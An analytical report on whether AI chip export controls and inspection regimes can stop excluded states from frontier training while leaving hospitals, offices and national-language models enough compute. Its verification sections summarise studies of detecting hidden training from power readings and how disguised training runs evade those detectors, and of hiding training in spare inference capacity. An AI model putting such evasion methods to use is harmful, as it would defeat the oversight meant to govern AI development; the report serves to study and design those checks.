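American officials faced a similar problem in the 1990s with supercomputers, which weapons designers used to simulate nuclear explosions and weather services used to make forecasts. They measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, a forerunner of TPP. From 1996, exports to a group of countries that included China, Russia and India needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for civil ones. On paper, this did more for ordinary users than today's chip rules, since the licence threshold for civil buyers was three and a half times the military one.

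Commodity chips soon overtook these limits. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a supercomputer because it was fast enough to fall under the export rules. Buyers could also get around limits on single machines by linking dozens of ordinary PCs into a cluster. The government raised the limit repeatedly, and by 2002 it was 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the civil limit of 1996.

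Something similar has started to happen with TPP. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, so it exceeded the 4,800 limit from the start. If chips' TPP quadruples every two years, as some of the association's members reported, a product line at a tenth of the limit will reach it in a little over three years. BIS can then either raise the limit, which lets through chips that are better for training, or leave it and restrict more of the ordinary market each year.

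The comparison with the 1990s is limited because many companies sold processors then, whereas only a few can now make the most advanced AI chips and the memory they need. Suppliers today can therefore probably maintain a limit for longer. This makes the controls more effective, but also leaves ordinary users in an excluded state with fewer alternatives when a limit starts to affect them.

### Altering the hardware

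Suppliers could sell excluded states chips that are physically unsuited to large training runs. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed a design called "fixed set" that would lock chips into small groups. Each chip would use cryptographic keys to identify a few partner chips and would block fast connections to any others.

A locked group of eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so it could run the hospital's model for many users at once. In 90 days it could perform about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP of training, so a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time would need 4,000 such groups connected over ordinary networks. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere have developed methods that let separate groups train for hundreds of steps before combining their results. Memory would also limit training, which stores about 16 bytes per parameter. A group could therefore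 train a model of at most roughly 40 billion parameters unless the developer moved some data elsewhere. Locking would make frontier training slower and more awkward, but not impossible.

This would burden ordinary users in several ways. The hospital could not fine-tune all the weights of its model, which takes about 16 chips, and would have to train a small set of added weights instead. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and would not fit in the group's memory at 8 bits per weight. Large models also cost less to run on large groups of chips. DeepSeek described using units of 320 chips to generate V3's answers, because spreading the model across many chips lets each chip serve more people. When a chip failed, the hospital would need the supplier to authorise a replacement, which would give the supplier continuing power over it.

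Slower links would be simpler to build. The 2022 limit was too loose to prevent serious training, as DeepSeek-V3 showed, so an effective cap would have to be much lower. Suppose the hospital spreads its model over eight chips and handles 100 requests together. For a model of typical shape, each chip must send and receive a total of about 0.9 gigabytes every time the system adds one token to all 100 answers. At 400 gigabytes a second this takes 2.3 milliseconds, about as long as the chip takes to read its share of the weights. At 20 gigabytes a second it takes 46 milliseconds, and the whole service runs roughly ten times slower. The hospital could avoid this by running a complete copy of the model on each chip, but an operator whose model is too large for one chip could not. The cap would therefore do the most harm to users of the largest open-weight models.

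Chips that can run inference but not training would be hard to make because the two use largely the same arithmetic. The backward pass in training, like inference, consists of multiplying and adding numbers in large tables. A manufacturer could leave out the longer number formats that training has traditionally used, but developers have been learning to do without them. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of V3's training, and in 2025 Nvidia researchers reported training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens mostly with 4-bit numbers. Removing the longer formats would also harm hospitals and laboratories that use the same chips for medical imaging or simulation, where small rounding errors can matter.

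The H20 instead combines low computing power with high bandwidth. Its buyers pay for a large processor that does a fraction of the arithmetic its size would allow. They also wait longer whenever a model has to read a lot of text, such as a patient's full history or a long contract.

A manufacturer could build a model's weights permanently into a chip. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, announced such a chip in 2026 for a model with 8 billion parameters. The chip runs that model very quickly, and its owner cannot use it to train a different large model. But models improve within months, and a hospital that bought the chip would have to replace it to get a better model. The hospital would also depend on the manufacturer's choice of model and language.

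Any inference chip that can load new weights can generate answers for reinforcement learning, even if it cannot compute the weight updates. A supplier that wanted to allow such chips for offices and hospitals but prevent their use in training would have to inspect the data centres where they run.

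## Checking that a data centre runs models without training them

The second premise could still hold if suppliers sold an excluded state ordinary AI chips on condition that it only ran models on them, and inspectors checked that it complied. Civil nuclear trade already works much like this. States without nuclear weapons can have nuclear materials and facilities if the International Atomic Energy Agency can verify that they use them peacefully. Scher and colleagues make the same comparison and report that the agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities and has over 1,400 cameras.

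*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys dozens of possible checks on AI chips, assuming that the state under inspection is rich, competent and willing to cheat. To show that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, inspectors would first exclude those too few or too weak to contribute to one. The owner of the remaining chips would then account for their use until the unexplained hours were too few for a forbidden run. Most of the methods need years of development, but Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors can often manage without them if they get more access, for example by reading the code that the chips run. Greater access would reduce privacy for users such as hospitals.

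### Declared chips and accounted hours

The owner first declares the chips and where they are. The MIRI draft gives members 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s and requires an update every 90 days. The registration includes serial numbers where available and details of the links between chips. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody moves or rewires them. This needs no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately.

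A supplier can check such a register against its own sales, but the register may leave out chips that the state has smuggled in or made itself. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but could identify the buildings housing only 15% of the total. Epoch AI searched public sources for large sites, so an intelligence agency could probably do better. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect the search for hidden chips to fail long before the monitoring of declared ones does.

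The share of the chips' time that the owner has to account for depends on the training threshold. In 90 days, at 40% of peak speed, the state with 10,000 H100s could perform 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is too little for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so counting the chips would be enough to rule one out over that period. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, the state would have to account for 68% of the chips' time. For the MIRI draft's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, it would have to account for 97%, so inspectors would have to check nearly everything that hospitals and offices did with the chips.

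### Training's rhythm in the power supply

Inspectors can often tell from outside whether chips are training. The chips in a large training run stop to exchange corrections about once a second, so the cluster's power use rises and falls at regular intervals. Chips that serve customers start and finish requests at different times, which obscures any such pattern. A single chip also draws noticeably less power while the software updates the weights, because it is mostly moving data through memory.

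In April 2026, Ansari reported that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Classifiers had reached 95% accuracy, but only in cloud services whose users were not trying to hide anything. Three studies have since filled part of this gap. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, from 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of one H200 to sample the current ten million times a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the readings of a single meter on a whole data centre's power supply. All three teams also tried to disguise training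 as other work.

| What the inspector measures | Main result | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's own readings, once a second | 98.2% accuracy, 3% false alarms | 43% to 87% accuracy |
| Current in one chip's power cables | 97% accuracy | 48% to 88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Power use of a whole data centre (simulated) | At least 96% detected, 1% false alarms | As little as 27% detected in five minutes, at least 87% over a day |

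In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought an operator could probably defeat such measurements with a small slowdown in training, perhaps 20%. Newer results suggest the slowdown would be larger. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28% to 69%. The one that best evaded the simulated meter needed 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computation to reach the same result in small-scale tests.

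The evidence is limited, since one study used a single chip and another used no real data centre. Rahman and Tajdari's method also depends on hardware that stops the owner from falsifying the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids that problem, but inspectors would need physical access to the machines and would probably have to be on site continuously.

A data centre that only runs models would set off about three false alarms a day if 1% of its five-minute readings were wrongly flagged as training. Kimpson and colleagues reduce this to about one every three years by judging a whole day's readings together. But their meter detects training by its regular cycle, so other work with a similar cycle also triggers it.

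A power reading doesn't show a training run's total computation or what the model is for. The hospital's hour of fine-tuning on 16 chips involves the same kind of weight updates as frontier training, so a good detector should flag it. If the chips are sold on the condition that they never train, the hospital can't use them to fine-tune its model. If the condition is only that no run exceeds a threshold, inspectors can calculate from the number of chips and hours that this run used only about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect, because it would probably look like inference while the model generated answers.

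### Slow links between groups of chips

Inspectors could also make a large training run impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest a looser version of RAND's fixed-set design, with groups of about 128 chips and very slow links between the groups. The design needs no new chips, because ordinary network equipment can limit the links' speed. Cameras can confirm that the limit stays in place, so nobody has to see the operator's code. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready within a year.

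The worked example uses Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model with 405 billion parameters. In ordinary training, each group of chips must send out a correction for every parameter and receive the combined corrections about every 6.2 seconds. This takes 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. When the same group runs the model, it reads roughly 40,000 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes a second, 1.5 million times less than in training.

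Better training methods close much of this gap. In experiments on models of up to about a billion parameters, groups of chips exchanged corrections over 100 times less often with little loss of quality. Other researchers compressed the corrections more than 100-fold during fine-tuning. If the two savings combine, training would need only 13.1 megabytes a second. Scher and Thiergart therefore arrive at a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, which would still allow inference but make even this training about 100 times slower. They present the limit as an illustration, and it is calculated rather than tested.

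The limit is more than enough for text, since the hospital's 2,000 daily summaries would pass through in two minutes. But a CT scan with 300 slices of 512 × 512 pixels, at two bytes per pixel, would take 21 minutes. Loading the hospital's 70-gigabyte model would take six and a half days, so the operator would occasionally need a fast connection. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing one every 48 hours.

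Slow links between groups of chips enforce a high training threshold better than a low one. At 40% of peak speed, a single group of 128 H100s would need 62 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but only seven and a half months for 10^24. Slow links also don't prevent the chips from being used to generate training data for use elsewhere, because that data is text and needs little bandwidth.

### Re-running a sample of answers

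Re-running logged work gives inspectors positive evidence of what the chips did. The operator records each request and answer, along with the model used and the random seed, a number that determines how the model randomly selects among likely tokens. Inspectors choose some of these records, re-run the requests through the declared model on a machine they trust, and compare the results with the recorded answers.

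Inspectors who rerun a logged prompt can't insist on getting exactly the same answer. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing, and in one test a model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts, even with random sampling turned off. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that feeds the logged answer back into the model and checks which token it would have chosen at each position with the same seed. More than 98% of tokens match. Within 300 tokens, the method almost always detects that an operator has swapped in a version of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight. It adds no cost for the operator, and the software is public.

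A small sample is enough to catch widespread cheating. If 1% of the hospital's records were false, a random sample of 300, or 0.5% of a month's summaries, would have a 95% chance of including at least one false record.

The sample covers only what the operator has logged. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable into and out of a data centre. The devices would store a cryptographic fingerprint of all the traffic, and auditors could later demand the matching data. An operator might still do hidden work but would struggle to get the results out unnoticed. The devices are at the design stage, and the team expects that a few engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

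An operator could also hide training in the spare capacity of chips that are running models. A chip that generates text may use only a tenth of its arithmetic capacity, and a log of genuine answers doesn't prove that the rest stayed idle. If hidden computation caused discrepancies, the operator might blame rounding differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes software that reproduces every rounding step, which would remove that excuse.

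### When inference itself needs monitoring

These checks leave inference unrestricted, which Barnett accepts only while no existing model is catastrophically dangerous. He defines that term broadly to include any model that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to build one that could, or be modified to do either. He also notes that AI companies are racing to automate AI research, so a model could meet this definition well before any model could cause a catastrophe by itself.

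Governments could then either search everything people ask models to do for forbidden work, such as weapons design or AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. Barnett cites methods for checking models, including one by Karvonen and colleagues. A hospital would probably prefer this check, because a search for forbidden work would require a person or program to read its doctors' requests. But each time the hospital fine-tuned its model, someone would have to approve the new weights.

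Small clusters would lose their exemption under either option. Barnett puts the weights of the top open-weight models at around one terabyte, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a cluster small enough to escape inspection under the MIRI draft could run one. Governments could not solve this by deleting the dangerous model, because no state can prove to another that it has destroyed every copy. Barnett concludes that containing such a model may be prohibitively difficult. A supplier club that agreed would have a strong reason to stop selling the chips.

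### The burden on hospitals and companies

A single hospital could stay below the MIRI draft's inspection threshold. Sixteen H100s running at a tenth of their peak speed could produce about 280,000 summaries a day, far more than the 2,000 the hospital needs. A hospital group or university with 24 chips would cross the threshold. It might have to move them to a larger monitored data centre and use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues don't consider overly onerous because cloud customers already work that way. But a hospital that bought its own chips to keep patients' notes on its premises would lose that benefit.

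Making sure the chips stay on site could be expensive. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare rely on inspectors at the site. The US nuclear regulator, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. If each inspector cost $100,000 a year, two would cost more over four years than the 24 chips, which were worth about $750,000 in 2025. Remote monitoring would be cheaper, but Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering inside the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

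The MIRI draft would also slow routine changes. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval, except in emergencies. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction. The draft also allows for devices that would let the coalition disable chips remotely. An excluded state might be reluctant to run its hospitals on chips that foreign governments could turn off.

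The risk to confidentiality varies with the method. Power readings contain none of the text in patients' notes, but re-running the model to check its records requires the notes, the answers and the model's weights. Scher and Thiergart would send these to a data centre that both sides trust to report only whether the records are correct, which they call "a tall order". The MIRI draft offers less intrusive methods to facilities sensitive for national security. For medical records, it relies on logging inspectors' access and on the principle that inspectors should see only what they need.

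Cryptography can in principle prove that a declared model produced an answer without revealing the notes or the weights, but exact proofs are still slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that the most efficient system its authors know of takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the same text. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes milliseconds, because it checks only random parts of the calculation and accepts approximate correctness.

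*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes another approach, in which a secure processor issues receipts for each chip's work. A hospital could then show that its declared work accounted for all its chips' capacity without handing over any patient notes. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such hardware is two to five years away. Both sides would also have to trust the hardware, and an excluded state would probably be buying it from the countries that were denying that state frontier training.

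## How much computing power everyday use requires

Suppliers could avoid most of these inspections if they could cap the number of chips an excluded state has, because a cap would not require access to data centres or patients' notes. The cap would spare ordinary use only if everyday work took far fewer chips than frontier training, as the argument's third premise claims. A worked example for a state of 50 million people, roughly the population of Spain, gives an idea of when that holds.

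### A state of 50 million people

Suppose each person uses 10,000 tokens a day, counting both the text a model reads and the text it writes. The state runs a model with 30 billion active parameters on its own H100s, which average 10% of their peak speed. The calculation has five steps:

- **Tokens:** 50 million × 10,000 = 5 × 10^11 a day.
- **Arithmetic per token:** 2 × 30 billion = 6 × 10^10 FLOP.
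- **Total arithmetic:** 5 × 10^11 × 6 × 10^10 = 3 × 10^22 FLOP a day.
- **Work done by one chip:** 10^15 × 0.1 × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10^18 FLOP a day.
- **Chips:** 3 × 10^22 ÷ 8.64 × 10^18 = about 3,500.

At the H100's release price, these chips would cost about $120 million, or $2.40 per person. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 32,000 H100s, nine times as many, and a run of 10^27 needs 320,000.

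If each person instead used a million tokens a day, as people might with AI agents working for them, the state would need 100 times as many chips. That is about 350,000 H100s, slightly more than the 10^27 run would need. The chips would cost about $12 billion, so many excluded states would run short of money before they reached a cap of that size.

### Checking the assumptions

The light case of 10,000 tokens per person per day is low by current standards. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. An average request there has about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output, so 10,000 tokens is about one and a half requests. The paper also cites an estimate that the world processes around 5 billion tokens a second, which works out at about 54,000 per person per day. At that rate the state would need 19,000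 H100s. The true figure may be lower, because models with far fewer than 30 billion active parameters probably process some of those tokens.

A model of that size is a reasonable choice for a state that relies on open weights. Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI ranked as the most capable open model in May 2026, has 32 billion active parameters out of a trillion. The hospital's 70-billion-parameter model uses all its weights for every token, so running it for the whole country would take 8,100 H100s.

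The best closed models probably need more computing power to run than efficient open ones. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run at once on the chips produced from 2025 to 2027. The estimate is about 1.9 billion with the efficient open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only 30 to 170 million with frontier models, according to Stewart's October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Running the same number of agents can therefore take 11 to 63 times as many chips with frontier models as with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

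The 10% utilisation is the least certain assumption, and a well-run fleet of new chips would do much better. Epoch AI fitted a model of inference to 111 benchmark runs and estimated that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips could write about 400,000 tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 while reading eight times as many. At that speed, 116 chips could process the state's 5 × 10^11 tokens in a day. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts a GB200 as about 2.5 H100s, so the 116 chips equal roughly 300 H100s, a twelfth of the original estimate.

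Part of the difference comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which H100s don't have the hardware for. The estimate also assumes that the model reads most of the tokens, which is more efficient than writing them, and that the machines always have enough requests to process together. A state with older chips, spread among many hospitals and companies that each run their own models, would do considerably worse. If people wrote 10,000 tokens a day and the model read another 80,000, serving them would take nine times as many of the same racks, equivalent to about 2,600 H100s.

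### Busy hours and idle nights

People in one country tend to be awake at the same time, so a fleet sized for average demand would be too small in the afternoon. If demand in the busiest hour is two and a half times the average, light use needs 8,700 H100s. Providers can reduce the peak a little. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has cut users' quotas at busy times and offered incentives to work outside them. Agents can also run long tasks at night, but a doctor with a patient waiting needs an answer right away.

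A fleet built for the busiest hour has spare capacity for the rest of the day. With 8,700 H100s and average demand for 3,500, about 5,200 would be free on average. Over 90 days, at 40% of peak speed, these could perform 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training, more than the European threshold, without delaying any user's request. The developer would lose some of this to stopping and restarting the run each day. Still, a supplier that allows a developer enough chips for good service at the busiest hour also lets it do a fair amount of training when demand is lower.

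### When agents do the work

Some companies already use far more than a million tokens per employee per day. Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 23.5 million each per day. If 2.1 million people in the state, about 4% of its population, used tokens at that rate, they alone would bring the national average to a million a day. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens.

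Software engineers are the heaviest users, and there are about 30 million of them worldwide. A country of 50 million people with a proportionate share would have about 185,000. At the Meta rate and 10% utilisation, these engineers alone would need 30,000 H100s, nearly as many as the 10^26 training run.

These token counts probably overstate the arithmetic required. A coding agent rereads the same files and instructions at every step, and the provider can store the results of processing that text instead of repeating the work. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a set of agentic coding sessions in which the machines could reuse more than 95% of these stored results. If an agent reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, and the chips process only 5% of what it reads, the arithmetic falls by a factor of about 11. The heavy case would then need around 30,000 H100s instead of 350,000.

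| Change to the calculation | H100s at 10,000 tokens a day | H100s at 1 million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,500 | 350,000 |
| 70 billion active parameters | 8,100 | 810,000 |
| 20% utilisation | 1,700 | 170,000 |
| Busiest hour at 2.5 times the average | 8,700 | 870,000 |
| New chips at Epoch AI's estimated speed | 300 | 32,000 |
| Reuse of 95% of the text read | Little change | 30,000 |

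The figure of 32,000 for new chips assumes requests with 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of coding agents. A state that had new chips and also reused stored text would need even fewer. The two savings don't fully multiply, because the chips must still fetch the stored data from memory for every token they write.

OpenAI's own staff provide a high estimate of individual demand. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's gross margin is about 50%, which would put the cost of the computing at $1,200 a day. At the late-2024 rental price of about $2 an hour per H100, that would pay for 25 H100s running day and night. If 14,000 people used AI this heavily, they would need 350,000 H100s.

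Few hospital clerks or shopkeepers will work like OpenAI's researchers, who don't pay list prices and whose job is to advance the technology. But the researchers' use was growing fast. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values it at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. Ordinary users would need only a small part of that growth to exceed the computing power assumed in the light case.

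### Where a cap could sit

If use is light, a cap of 20,000 H100s would let the state's civil demand more than double, even at the busiest hour. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would take four years on all of those chips, even if nobody used them for anything else. The cap is much weaker against a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because the full fleet could finish that run in about five months.

At lower thresholds, no cap on the total number of chips could block training and still allow light everyday use. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs 3,200 H100s and one of 10^24 needs 320, both fewer than light use requires in the basic calculation. A supplier club that adopted the MIRI draft's ban therefore could not enforce it through such a cap without also cutting most people's everyday use. New chips running at Epoch AI's estimated speed would narrow the overlap, but even the 300 H100-equivalents needed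 for an average day could nearly complete the smaller run in 90 days.

The thresholds in American rules fall both below and above what a country of 50 million would need for light use. The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve companies from arms-embargoed countries applies above roughly 760 H100s, enough for light use by 11 million people. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries about 50,000 H100s through 2027. A country of 50 million could have used those to generate about 144,000 tokens per person per day, or 58,000 if it kept enough capacity for the busiest hour, which would have covered the current world average. The same chips would also have been enough for a 10^26 training run, but not for a 10^27 run.

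Under heavy use, a cap that allowed 350,000 civil chips would also permit the 10^27 run, while preventing that run would leave some of the agents without chips. The savings from new hardware and stored text could make it possible to meet civil demand and still prevent a 10^27 run, but either one alone would still leave civil demand at about the number of chips needed for a 10^26 run. Suppliers would then have to inspect what the chips were being used for, or keep them abroad and sell access.

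Use could go from light to heavy quickly. Epoch AI finds that the number of tokens processed has been growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and worldwide, while the capacity to serve them grows 3.4-fold a year. If a person who now uses 10,000 tokens a day increased their use tenfold a year, they would use a million a day in two years.

Falling costs could offset a tenfold rise in tokens if people were content with today's quality. According to Stewart, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. But the computing power required may have fallen less, because part of the decline in cost may come from better chips or lower prices, neither of which helps a state that can't replace its H100s. Cheaper AI also encourages people to give it more work. A cap set for light use would therefore probably need frequent revision, and suppliers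 would have to raise it for civil users while better algorithms gave them reasons to lower it.

### How companies divide their chips

Civil demand and frontier training also overlap in AI companies' budgets. In 2024, OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research computing spread over several years, according to press reports compiled by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that in 2025 OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference that year. Epoch AI derived the inference figure from Anthropic's revenue and reported gross margin.

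The worldwide split is harder to establish. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest goes to cloud customers and to companies that use AI for purposes such as choosing advertisements. The worldwide split therefore can't be inferred from the split at OpenAI or Anthropic.

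Ege Erdil argues in an article for Epoch AI that developers' computing budgets for training and inference should be similar, because more of one can make up for less of the other. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of computing power for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training allows a tenth as much inference at the same quality, the developer can switch to 10 units of each, reducing the total from 101 to 20.

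The general result takes a little algebra. Let T be the computing power spent on training and I the amount spent on inference. Suppose that increasing training by β orders of magnitude saves α orders of magnitude of inference. For a small shift t along this trade-off, the total is:

T × 10^(βt) + I × 10^(−αt)

At the combination that uses the least computing power, a small shift in either direction doesn't reduce the total, so the slope at t = 0 is zero. This gives βT = αI. Training should therefore receive α/(α + β) of the total and inference β/(α + β).

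Ruiloba Portilla's token counts imply that one order of magnitude of training compute replaces about 1.2 orders of magnitude of inference compute. At that exchange rate, training would receive 55% of the compute and inference 45%. Even if one order of magnitude of training replaced two of inference, training would receive only twice as much compute as inference. One budget would be at least ten times the other only if the exchange rate were at least ten to one in either direction, and Erdil finds no evidence of that.

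The reported budgets fit this prediction but are only a loose test of it. Erdil's argument is about the computing power that goes into a model, while the companies' figures include experiments and failed ideas. Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for a small share of research and development computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. A company that spends as much on inference as on all its research might therefore be spending several times more on inference than it did on the run that produced its current model. Erdil also acknowledges that the trade-off may stop holding at some point, and that developers have to guess future demand when they decide how long to train.

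For a supplier, the important assumption is that the same organisation pays for both training and use. A state that downloads a finished model pays nothing for its training, so it has no training budget to balance against use. Its demand for computing power depends on how many people it serves, whereas the size of a frontier training run depends on how much money the leading developers can recover from users worldwide.

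At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and served around a billion people. If half of that computing power ran models for users, 50 million users would account for about 43,500 H100s, which is twelve times the estimate for light use and an eighth of the estimate for heavy use. This figure includes the business and agent use that the light case leaves out, but it mixes data from slightly different dates.

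At this rate, the state's civil fleet would have more chips than a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs, but far fewer than one of 10^27 FLOP needs. A state with eight times the population would need about 350,000 H100s, so a cap that leaves enough chips for everyday use in a medium-sized country could leave too few in a very large one. Suppliers could set the cap per person instead, but that would give the largest countries enough chips for frontier training.

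### Wide use without frontier training

Several countries already use AI heavily without training frontier models. Microsoft's January 2026 report *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28% in the United States. Microsoft based these estimates on anonymised records of activity on its own products, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. The estimates are sensitive to those adjustments, especially where many people use phones without Microsoft software.

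Surveys found similar results in northern Europe. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reported that 56% of people aged 16 to 74 in Norway and 48% in Denmark had used generative AI in the three months before its 2025 survey. The EU average was 33%. Microsoft's estimate for Norway was about ten percentage points lower, perhaps partly because Microsoft used a different method and age range.

None of these countries has a developer at the frontier. The Emirates came closest with Falcon 180B, a model that a state-funded institute trained on 3.5 trillion tokens in 2023. The training rule gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for that run, less than a fifth of GPT-4's training compute. People in the Emirates mostly use models that foreign companies trained.

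Adoption figures count people, so someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as much as someone with ten agents. Anthropic's usage data come closer to measuring how much people use AI. In its September 2025 *Economic Index*, Singapore's share of conversations with Claude was 4.6 times its share of the working-age population, compared with 3.6 times for the United States. The data cover only one company's service, but they suggest that Singapore's high adoption doesn't just reflect many people trying AI once.

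People have since come to use AI more often. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that, in polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos, the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that people around the world use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of tasks, the longer they have had it. If use in the Emirates and Norway has grown in the same way, the 2025 figures understate how much computing power people there now need.

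Norway, Singapore and the Emirates are good evidence that offices, schools and hospitals can use AI widely without a domestic frontier training run, but much weaker evidence that a small number of chips is enough. A Norwegian's question may be processed in a data centre in Sweden or Virginia, so the chips in Norway are only part of what its people use. All three countries can also buy AI services from American companies, while a state fully excluded by suppliers could not.

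## Fine-tuning and national-language models

Most everyday use of AI involves no training, but the argument's third premise also requires that any training ordinary users do need stays below the threshold. The hospital's fine-tuning, at 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP, is well below it. A state that wants a model for its own language and institutions is a harder case, because several governments have backed training runs tens of thousands of times larger than the hospital's.

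### Why a state may want its own training

A tokeniser splits text into tokens for a model to process. Developers build the tokeniser from a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words stay whole while words in many other languages break into pieces. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it published an example sentence that its previous tokeniser had split into 27 tokens in English and 145 in Gujarati. Extra tokens make a model slower and more expensive to use. If a language needed twice as many tokens as the earlier calculation assumed, light use by 50 million people would take about 7,000 H100s instead of 3,500.

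A developer can close much of this gap with a better tokeniser. GPT-4o's tokeniser needed 24 tokens for the English sentence and 33 for the Gujarati one. The Indian company Sarvam AI reported that its small model Sarvam-1 used 1.4 to 2.1 tokens per word in Indian languages, compared with four to eight for earlier multilingual models.

The gap in quality has narrowed too, at least for widely spoken languages. OpenAI tests its models on an exam professionally translated into 14 languages. In Yoruba, a major West African language, GPT-4o scored 62% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored about 81%. GPT-5 still did better in Spanish, Hindi and Arabic, scoring about 90% in each. The exam mostly covers general academic subjects, so a good score in Yoruba doesn't show that a model knows Nigerian law.

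Small languages and dialects remain much harder. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of Switzerland's public language model. Bilingual colleagues and contacts of the team rated translations without knowing which model had written them. For German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, the 8-billion-parameter Apertus scored 77 out of 100, while two other European open models scored below 4. No model scored above 35 for English into Bernese German. The raters did not assess any frontier models.

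Speech recognition shows similar differences between languages. The larger Apertus model got about 14% of words wrong in English, 31% in Ukrainian and 45% in Polish, and the other open models that Xu and colleagues tested did worse in Ukrainian and Polish. A doctor who dictates notes in Polish could not rely on any of these models.

Governments also have reasons besides language to want their own models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, warns that general models may answer legal questions with assumptions from foreign law. A ministry may also refuse to send tax or medical records abroad for training, and a foreign provider can raise its prices or suspend its service. According to a bibliography entry in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), export controls covered Anthropic's Claude Fable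 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from 12 to 30 June 2026. A hospital that depended on either model would have needed a substitute for those 18 days.

### The options in order of cost

Leaving the model's weights unchanged takes the least compute. A user can put a glossary or the relevant statute into the prompt, or use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to each request. Adding 5,000 tokens of law to a question takes the hospital's 70-billion-parameter model 7 × 10^14 FLOP, less than a second of an H100's time at full speed. Officials can update the collection on the day a law changes. Lu and colleagues report that a Singaporean government agency, SkillsFuture Singapore, uses retrieval to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter. But retrieval helps little if the model reads the language badly.

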